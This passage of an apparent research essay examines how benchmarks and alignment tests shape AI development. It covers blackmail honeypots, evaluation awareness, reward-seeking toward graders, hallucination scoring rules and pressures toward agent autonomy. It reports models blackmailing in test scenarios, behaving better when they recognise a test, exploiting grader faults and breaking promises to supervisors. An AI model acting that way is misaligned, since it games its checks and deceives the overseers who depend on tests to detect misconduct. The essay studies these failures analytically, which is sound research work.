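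Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios.

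### Why the advice carried further

The advice format was not enough by itself. After drafting each answer, Claude reread the relevant part of the constitution and revised the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. They think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct choices.

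Related work at Anthropic supports this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave before giving them alignment training. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical alignment training, so what a model learns from examples of good behaviour can depend on what it learned earlier.

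Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar method on the blackmail problem. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. They also took ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests, varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the request. With these changes, Sonnet 4's honeypot results improved faster during reinforcement learning. In tests on a Haiku-sized model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

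These results are good evidence that training on test-like cases can make an alignment test useless as a warning of misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues call the practice risky because it reduces "our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one particular trick, when the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

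The evidence that teaching reasons solves the problem is less complete. The same company designed the training, the honeypots and the wider assessment. The researchers also compared many versions of their data by honeypot score, so the test influenced the training even when the data contained nothing resembling it. This influence is much weaker than that of direct practice, and years of similar reuse did little harm to ImageNet's rankings. But after enough rounds, a developer could end up with data that happens to suit three particular dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

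### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it does, its score will be better than its conduct elsewhere. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the test situations. Let $r_1$ be its rate of misconduct when it recognises a test and $r_0$ its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The evaluator measures

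$$m = a\,r_1 + (1 - a)\,r_0.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a tenth of the tests, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 18%. If it later learns to recognise nine tenths of them, the measured rate drops to 2%, even though its behaviour outside the tests hasn't changed.

Training on test-like cases could cause such a drop without anyone intending it. The model sees thousands of contrived dilemmas, each followed by the right response, and may learn to associate the two. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the model learned a narrow rule about dilemmas of this kind and never distinguished tests from real situations. Either way, the honeypot score would improve but the wider assessment would not.

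Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. There was a similar doubt about Claude Fable 5.2's conduct in Vending-Bench. An evaluator who finds signs of recognition therefore knows that the score is less reliable, but not necessarily whether it is too high or too low.

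More realistic tests should help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast two versions of a scenario in which a company is about to replace an AI system. In the questionnaire version, the system reads in a few lines that it will be retired and could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. In the realistic version, an email mentions the replacement in passing, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office chat. Their main point is that an agent has to work out the situation for itself, but the realistic version also contains far fewer hints that somebody is testing it. Such tests take more work to build, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* found that 34 of its 40 benchmarks run in sandboxes, closed-off environments where the agent's actions have no real effects.

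### Good conduct that depends on the grader

A model might also behave well because it has learned that graders reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the input indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

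Researchers can't measure this tendency reliably by telling a model what the grader wants, because the model may not believe them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model had learned. They made two copies of it and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain way of writing Python code, called a list comprehension, while users prefer an ordinary loop. The other copy read the reverse. Then both copies wrote code, and the team compared how often each used list comprehensions:

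$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader prefers it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{user prefers it}).$$

If the copies use comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. It matters that the articles set the grader against someone else, because otherwise the model might have used comprehensions on the assumption that users wanted them too, or because it had just read a lot about them.

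The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the articles set other authorities against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

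The next experiment applied the same method to honesty. In one test, the model can complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. One copy of each version had read that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite. The two copies of the early version behaved much alike, but in the late version, honesty depended far more on what the copy had read about the grader. A second honesty test gave the same pattern.

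The team tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faults in its graders, and this training raised the model's grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model, which Redwood thought had picked up the habit less strongly. The team also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

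The result may not hold for all models. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained by reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, and it's unclear which differences matter.

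If a developer adds an honesty test to reinforcement learning, an honest model and a reward-seeking one can earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against misconduct may then only update the model's picture of what graders want. The score would rise in both cases, but the reward-seeking model might stop behaving well once it concluded that nobody was grading it. In Anthropic's experiments, a wider set of tests could expose the narrow training, but a strong reward-seeker might do well on those tests too, as long as it believed each one was graded.

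Comparing two copies of a model avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a single score. But it requires access to the model's training, so outside evaluators could use it only on open models or with a company's help. So far, it has shown how strongly behaviour responds to beliefs about graders in a few tests, but not how often the late versions of o3 would have been dishonest in real use.

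### Whether more varied training would help

Kutasov and colleagues recommend countering narrow training by training on many different situations, and their experiment with unused tools supports this. But for a fixed amount of computing, variety could also favour strategies that work across many training environments, and seeking reward may be one of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like this one.

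A made-up example shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer splits 100,000 practice attempts evenly among environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 10,000 attempts to develop if there are ten environments, but only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that helps in every environment can be reinforced in all 100,000 attempts either way. Working out what the grader rewards and producing it is such a strategy, because every environment has a grader.

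Honesty could spread in the same way if every environment rewarded it. Variety could therefore help or hurt, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the graders. Anthropic's varied exercises all rewarded refusing harmful requests. In a typical large training run, however, most environments reward finishing a task, and some of their graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. Adding a few hundred honesty tests to such a run would give the model more practice at being honest in those tests, but also a few hundred more graders to figure out. The developer couldn't tell from rising scores whether the model had learned to be honest or only learned what the graders reward.

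## Grading that rewards guessing, and the proposal to change it

Like honesty tests, the scoring rules of ordinary benchmarks can affect how a model behaves. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a model that answers "I don't know" scores no better than one that invents an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models continue to hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper proposes changing how benchmarks are scored while keeping their tasks the same.

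### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Under the usual rule, answering earns $p$ points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero. The model therefore scores best by always answering, even when it has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday.

Now suppose each wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still earns zero. The expected score for answering is

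$$p - L(1 - p),$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the test's designer therefore sets the penalty to

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would average $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ points by answering, so it should abstain. Under the old rule, the same guess would average 0.6 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.2 points under the new rule, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$.

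OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −51 and the newer one −4.

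The older model's lead seems to have come entirely from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison for a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and told both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

### Where the false answers come from

The 2025 paper traces the errors themselves to pretraining. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate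 how many had not been seen. The theorem applies to models whose probabilities match their training text in a certain sense. Later training can break that match by teaching a model to say "I don't know", so hallucination isn't inevitable.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which this proof extends, defines truth only by the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This proof separates valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Neither simplification affects the grading argument, which is only arithmetic about expected scores.

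The arithmetic shows that guessing raises the expected score, but not how much developers respond to that. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". When the paper appeared, OpenAI had already released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so the incentive doesn't always determine what gets released. The effect is probably strongest where developers use the same rule as a training reward. In the coding environments modelled on SWE-bench, for example, a broken fix and an honest "I couldn't fix this" both score zero, so the reward doesn't favor the second.

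### Why regrade the main tests

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench, the science test GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them mark each answer, or each part of it, right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, saying "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reply with some factual errors could get 5 or 6. Ten is a small sample, but AI companies quote many of these tests when they release models.

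Tests that penalise hallucination already existed, and Kalai and colleagues think adding more would achieve little. They contrast hallucination with the habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. But a model that learns to abstain scores higher on the hallucination test and lower on all the accuracy tests.

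The number companies report also matters more than what a test's designers intend. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says a model should ideally answer as many questions correctly as possible while minimizing wrong answers. But developers often report only the accuracy, and the 2026 paper cites Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example.

It's less clear that every test should penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding new features. Kalai and colleagues propose regrading SWE-bench, which is a coding test. A programmer can run a doubtful fix and discard it if it fails, so a wrong attempt does less harm than a false fact in a medical answer. But somebody still has to check the fix, so a small penalty might be reasonable.

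### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, a practice the 2026 paper calls an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best when it is heavy and a bold one when it is light, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. One model can adapt to any penalty that is stated.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models to see whether penalties would change what developers choose. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question.

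| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | The same, with the safeguard | Penalty of 1, rule stated | The same, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who cares about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, and one who faces the penalty would adopt it for all four. The penalty reverses the decision even if nobody tells the models about it, but telling them did improve their scores. With a penalty of 1 and no safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it wasn't told the rule and 0.18 when it was. The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still would have scored higher by refusing every question.

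Smaller models hardly respond to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which means a larger penalty for mistakes, lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

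These models may be unable to estimate how likely they are to be right, but that can't be the whole explanation. Moon also told them the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to submit it, and the threshold still made little difference. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept giving wrong answers when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a right answer.

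Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. At 30%, where it should have answered more often than at 50%, it answered 17% of questions instead of 31%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to over 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence undid its caution too.

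Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Anthropic had a similar problem with honeypots, where training on one kind of situation did little for conduct elsewhere. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a 2026 study of products that look up documents before they answer, avoids the problem Kalai and colleagues raise by not telling the products about the penalty, so it measures how they behave by default. Its penalty of 4 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence.

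### Tests that adopted penalties

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, the most prominent test that penalises wrong answers, in November 2025, two months after the first paper. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions and gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the test, cites Kalai and colleagues when explaining the penalty.

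*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company then added AA-Omniscience to the fourth version of its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten tests in the survey by Kalai and colleagues. The change puts a penalty for wrong answers into a widely used leaderboard, though it isn't the regrading they asked for.

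The leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (autumn 2026) depends on the scoring rule. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its other published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table shows what the same answers would earn under different penalties.

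| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | −130 | 14 |

ImageNet's ranking survived a complete change of photographs, and here the ranking reverses without a change to a single question. An evaluator who dislikes what a benchmark encourages may therefore be able to keep the tasks, which are the expensive part, and rewrite the rule. (Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if it had faced a penalty of 9, so the last row exaggerates the gap.)

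Whether a scoring rule discourages guessing depends on its exact numbers. The prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) offer 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. *VB* (2026), a test about what is visible in a picture, gives 0.25 for abstaining, nothing for a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence for a right one. This rule is meant to reward restraint, but a model that flips a coin between the two possible answers and claims to be certain can expect 0.5, twice what it would get for abstaining.

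The Intelligence Index has a similar quirk. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. Suppose a model knows half the answers and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It earns 6.5 points towards the Index if it guesses and 10 if it abstains, so the rule rewards caution in this case. But a model that refused every question would earn 5 points, as many as one that answered everything and got half right.

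### Whether models changed

The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from just under 30% in November 2025 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 17% by April 2026 (a version of Grok 4.20) and 4% in autumn 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon). Google's improvement was especially large, since TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* had reported a rate of 91% for that earlier model. Artificial Analysis removed some questions in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

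Other companies' best models still guess a lot. Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model in April 2026, at 57%. The website Live in the Future gives the model's hallucination rate as 86%, so OpenAI had not followed its own researchers' advice very far. Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about two thirds, although Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates when the test began.

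That early lead is also evidence against giving the scoring rule too much weight. Anthropic's models were ranked on the same accuracy-based leaderboards as other companies' models and still abstained more, so a company's own choices can outweigh the incentive to guess. A one-point penalty for wrong answers doesn't force caution either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch mainly because it answered more questions correctly, while its hallucination rate stayed high.

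Google may have trained its Gemini 4 models to abstain because of AA-Omniscience, because customers complained about invented answers, or both. The improvement came after this test, which penalises errors, so the test may have contributed, but Google's motives aren't public. It would help to know whether the Gemini 4 models also abstain more on tests that don't penalise errors, where abstaining lowers their scores.

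## What the cases share and how far tests explain the move to autonomy

The last column of this table shows how strong the evidence is that each test caused the change beside it, not how large the effect was.

| Test | Original purpose | Public ranking | Tasks usable for training | Customers wanted the same thing | What changed afterwards | Evidence that the test caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
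| ImageNet | Compare image recognition programs | Yes | Yes | Partly | The field moved to large neural networks | Good for the timing, weak for the direction |
| GLUE | Encourage models that share knowledge across tasks | Yes | Yes | Partly, but they also wanted writing | Two-way pretrained models led for about 18 months | Moderate |
| ARC-AGI | Redirect research | Yes | Yes | No, for the puzzles themselves | Small puzzle-solving models, new scaffolds | Good for contest entries, weak for large companies |
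| SWE-bench Verified | Warn of autonomy risk | Yes | Yes, cheaply | Yes | Mass training on bug repairs | Good for the training method, weak for coding agents in general |
| METR's time horizon | Track autonomy risk | No, but the graph shows who leads | Mostly private, but easy to imitate | Yes | Horizons grew faster, investors cited the graph | Weak |
| Vending-Bench | Test coherence and warn of money-making ability | Yes | Yes, at high cost | Yes | Balances rose, companies quoted them | Very weak |
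| Honeypots | Detect misconduct | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Blackmail in the tests nearly vanished | Strong, from controlled experiments |
| Right-or-wrong grading | Measure accuracy | Yes | Yes, as a reward rule | No, for invented answers | Many models kept guessing | Moderate |

The evidence is best for the honeypots because Anthropic trained copies of one model in different ways and compared them, which nobody can do with a whole industry. Among the other cases, it is best where a test led developers to build something customers weren't asking for. Nobody was paying for programs that solve coloured grids, so a small model built to solve them probably exists because of ARC-AGI. With coding agents, customers wanted the same abilities that the test measured, so either the test or customer demand could explain what developers did. A weak rating therefore means that the test's effect is hard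 to detect, though it could still be large.

The time and money needed to train on a test also seem to matter. Businesses want the skills that SWE-bench Verified and Vending-Bench measure, and companies quoted both scores when they released models. Developers later trained on hundreds of thousands of bug repairs, but there is no sign that anyone did the same with simulated vending machines, which are much slower and more expensive to train on.

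A test's intended purpose is a poor guide to how companies use it. GPQA, a set of science questions that non-experts can't answer even with a web search, was meant for research on how people can check answers they couldn't have produced themselves. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. The hardest version of GPQA was the second most popular overall and the most popular among Western developers. None of the benchmarks addressed safety, although the study left out model cards, where companies usually report safety results.

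### Most benchmarks don't catch on

These eight cases are famous, so they are a biased sample. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 vision and language benchmarks listed on the website Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most-used 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. Ott and colleagues estimated that the website had captured only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that looked neglected were probably in use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of dataset use from 2015 to 2020, also found that researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, though Ott and colleagues note that language research was an exception.

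AI companies' choices of benchmarks are just as scattered. Baack and colleagues found that 63% of the benchmarks in their collection appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% in only one announcement. A benchmark that one company cites once is unlikely to influence the whole industry. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

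Ott and colleagues compared 20 widely used datasets with 20 rarely used ones to find out what makes a benchmark popular. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, while none of the others did. The popular ones also tended to cover more kinds of task. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The sample is small, and builders who set up a leaderboard may also have done more to make their data easy to use.

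Researchers and companies are more likely to adopt a benchmark if it measures something they already want to improve. So progress in AI would closely follow the popular benchmarks even if those benchmarks had no effect on what people chose to work on. A history of famous benchmarks will therefore tend to overstate their influence.

Two studies come a little closer to measuring that influence. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, looked at about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. Groups that spanned several institutions and worked on a benchmark repeatedly were more likely to set records on it. These groups were presumably designing their systems to do well on the test, which fits the steering explanation, but groups that persist may also have more money and staff. The team warns against applying the findings to less popular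 benchmarks.

The other study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough check of whether companies train hardest for the benchmarks they report most often. If they do, those benchmarks should saturate sooner. The study measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks by how close together the top five models' scores were, and rated 29 as highly saturated. But saturation had almost no relationship with how often a benchmark appeared in companies' technical reports (a correlation of 0.05).

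This is mild evidence against a strong effect from publicity. But the measure could mislead, because a company that trained hard for one test might pull ahead of its rivals and make the test look less saturated. Most of the benchmarks taken from company reports also had to appear in at least five reports to be included, so we can learn little from the comparison about tests that companies ignore.

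### What companies sell and what they say they want

Commercial demand is the main rival explanation for the move toward agents. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but this total covers everything the company sells, not just coding agents. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) adds that non-coding users at business customers average under $75 a month. This hints that coding accounts for the heavier spending, but it doesn't show coding's share.

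No benchmark prize is on this scale. Anthropic's revenue over those six months was about 8,000 times the prize fund of ARC Prize's 2026 contest. Some of that revenue may depend on benchmark scores, if business customers use them to choose a supplier, but nobody has measured how many sales a few extra points would bring.

AI companies also have research goals that require autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in such filings, so the filings are better evidence of motive than a launch post. A model that does research on its own has to plan, keep track of earlier results and work for long periods without help, so Anthropic would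 want these abilities even if METR had never measured them. But the filing dates from October 2026, so we can't tell from it what the company wanted before these tests became famous, or whether the tests influenced its goals.

### Separate answers for agency, memory and autonomy

Agency here means choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. Tests contributed to its development but were not the main cause. SWE-bench gave developers a method for turning old bug reports into exercises, and several developers copied it closely. They would probably have built coding agents anyway, because customers wanted them.

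Many tests of agents also arrived after the agents did. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found date from 2025, and 12 of the 13 on using tools date from 2024 or 2025. During 2025, companies' announcements featured agent tests more often and mathematics and coding tests less often. Companies had been entering coding agents on the SWE-bench leaderboards since at least mid-2024, so some of these benchmarks were catching up with existing products. (Older agent tests that had fallen out of use by 2025 wouldn't appear in this data.)

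None of the eight cases shows a test causing developers to build better memory, although ARC-AGI-3 and Vending-Bench both reward it. Long coding sessions are a more likely cause. Companies rarely explain why they build a particular feature, so tests could have had a small effect that went unnoticed.

Autonomy requires both the ability to finish a job without help and permission to do so. The tests clearly encourage the ability. SWE-bench's scoring rule gives no credit for asking a sensible question, and a program can grade METR's tasks without anyone's help. Training on such tasks probably teaches models to keep working when an employee would check with a colleague. But time horizons had been growing since 2019, years before SWE-bench or METR's graph existed, so neither started the trend.

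None of the eight tests measures whether an agent is allowed to spend money or change live software without approval. Companies and their customers decide that, and they have a reason to allow it, since an agent that keeps stopping for approval saves less labour. Commercial demand and the companies' research goals probably explain most of the move to autonomy. The tests may have sped up the move somewhat, and they probably made models better at short jobs with a clear right answer than at work that requires consulting people.

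### An illustration of how tests shift effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a worker has several duties, strong rewards for the one that is easiest to measure can draw effort away from the others. The same reasoning applies to a developer who can work on autonomy or on oversight (the tools and habits that let people see and correct what an agent does). The model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

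The developer has one unit of effort and puts a share $a$ into autonomy and a share $s$ into oversight, so that $a + s = 1$. It chooses the split that maximises

$$A\sqrt{a} + S\sqrt{s},$$

where $A$ and $S$ are the strengths of all the rewards for each kind of work, including sales, investment and test scores. The square roots mean that each extra bit of effort earns less than the one before. At the best split, a little more effort earns the same amount on either side:

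$$\frac{A}{2\sqrt{a}} = \frac{S}{2\sqrt{s}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{a}{s} = \left(\frac{A}{S}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the rewards for autonomy are five times as strong as those for oversight. The table shows what happens when a new test adds 0.2 to either side.

| Rewards | Effort on autonomy | Effort on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No new test ($A = 5$, $S = 1$) | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Test of autonomy ($A = 5.2$, $S = 1$) | 96.4% | 3.6% |
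| Test of oversight ($A = 5$, $S = 1.2$) | 94.6% | 5.4% |

The autonomy test moves the split by 0.3 percentage points, and the oversight test moves it by 1.6 points in the other direction. For very small additions, rewarding oversight has $A/S$ times as large an effect as rewarding autonomy, or five times in this example. When customers already pay heavily for autonomy, one more reason to work on it makes little difference. Still, the effect on oversight isn't trivial, since the autonomy test cuts oversight effort by about 7% and the oversight test raises it by about 42%.

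The most important of the several assumptions behind this result is that autonomy is already much better rewarded. If $A$ and $S$ were both 1, the same autonomy test would raise effort on autonomy from 50% to 59%. Tests should therefore influence developers most when they have little other reason to work on what is tested, as with ARC-AGI's puzzles.

The model also holds total effort constant, but a test that attracts investment could matter far more than one that only changes how a company divides its staff. If METR's graph led investors to put in 10% more money and the split stayed the same, effort on autonomy would rise by 9.6 points, over 30 times the effect of the autonomy test in the table. Effort on oversight would also rise by 10%, but the gap between the two would widen.

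The result also depends on the square roots, which make each extra unit of effort earn less than the last. If each unit earned as much as the last, the developer would put everything into autonomy, and neither test would change anything. The two kinds of work might also support each other. If customers refused to let an agent act alone until they could check what it had done, demand for autonomy would raise effort on oversight as well.

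Finally, the model assumes that effort spent on an oversight test produces real oversight. In Anthropic's experiments, training on test-like honeypots improved the honeypot score but not the score on the wider assessment. If that happened here, effort could shift by the full 1.6 points without improving safety.

### Whether benchmarks discard ideas that matter later

Apart from any effect on how developers divide their effort among known goals, benchmarks could do harm by depriving ideas of support before anyone recognises their value. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking research by benchmark scores imposes an "exaptation tax" by making such ideas less likely to survive. In biology, exaptation is when a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals'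 ancestors became part of the ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps them alive in the meantime.

Their main historical example is the shift from neural networks to support vector machines in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Researchers switched because support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time. The LSTM, a neural network designed to retain information over long sequences, appeared in 1997 and attracted few citations for years, but later powered voice assistants.

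Machine translation followed a similar path. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a new approach has to compete with methods that already have purpose-built software and years of tuning. They accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, and argue only that the pressure to compete on scores can delay such a change.

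These examples don't clearly show that benchmarks caused the delay. Koch and Peterson found that the main methods of the 1990s and 2000s were about equally accurate, and that neural networks lost popularity largely because they were hard to train. A translation network built in 1997 would probably have done badly by any standard, given the computers and data available.

The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks is a counterexample. In these systems, one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. The paper didn't claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

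The history of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, also complicates the argument. Attention came out of research on translation, and Lotfi and colleagues use this history to show the value of separate communities with their own standards. But they also use translation as an example of a field where benchmarks held back new approaches, so a field that relied heavily on benchmarks produced one of the most widely reused ideas in AI.

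All of these ideas survived, which makes it hard to argue that others were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe an innovation that researchers never pursued. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will matter. They also cite research showing that the range of topics in AI has stopped growing, though they accept that computing costs and companies' priorities contributed. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, adds that reviewers often treat size and complexity as signs of depth. A small, clear experiment can then go unpublished because its author can't afford to run a large model.

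This possible loss has to be weighed against the disputes that benchmarks have helped settle. DARPA's speech contests helped statistical methods win over researchers who had dismissed them, and ImageNet did the same for deep learning, which Lotfi and colleagues say benchmarks had pushed aside. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have taken many more years, and perhaps still wouldn't have come by 2023. That may be too pessimistic, since neural networks were also improving on other tasks.

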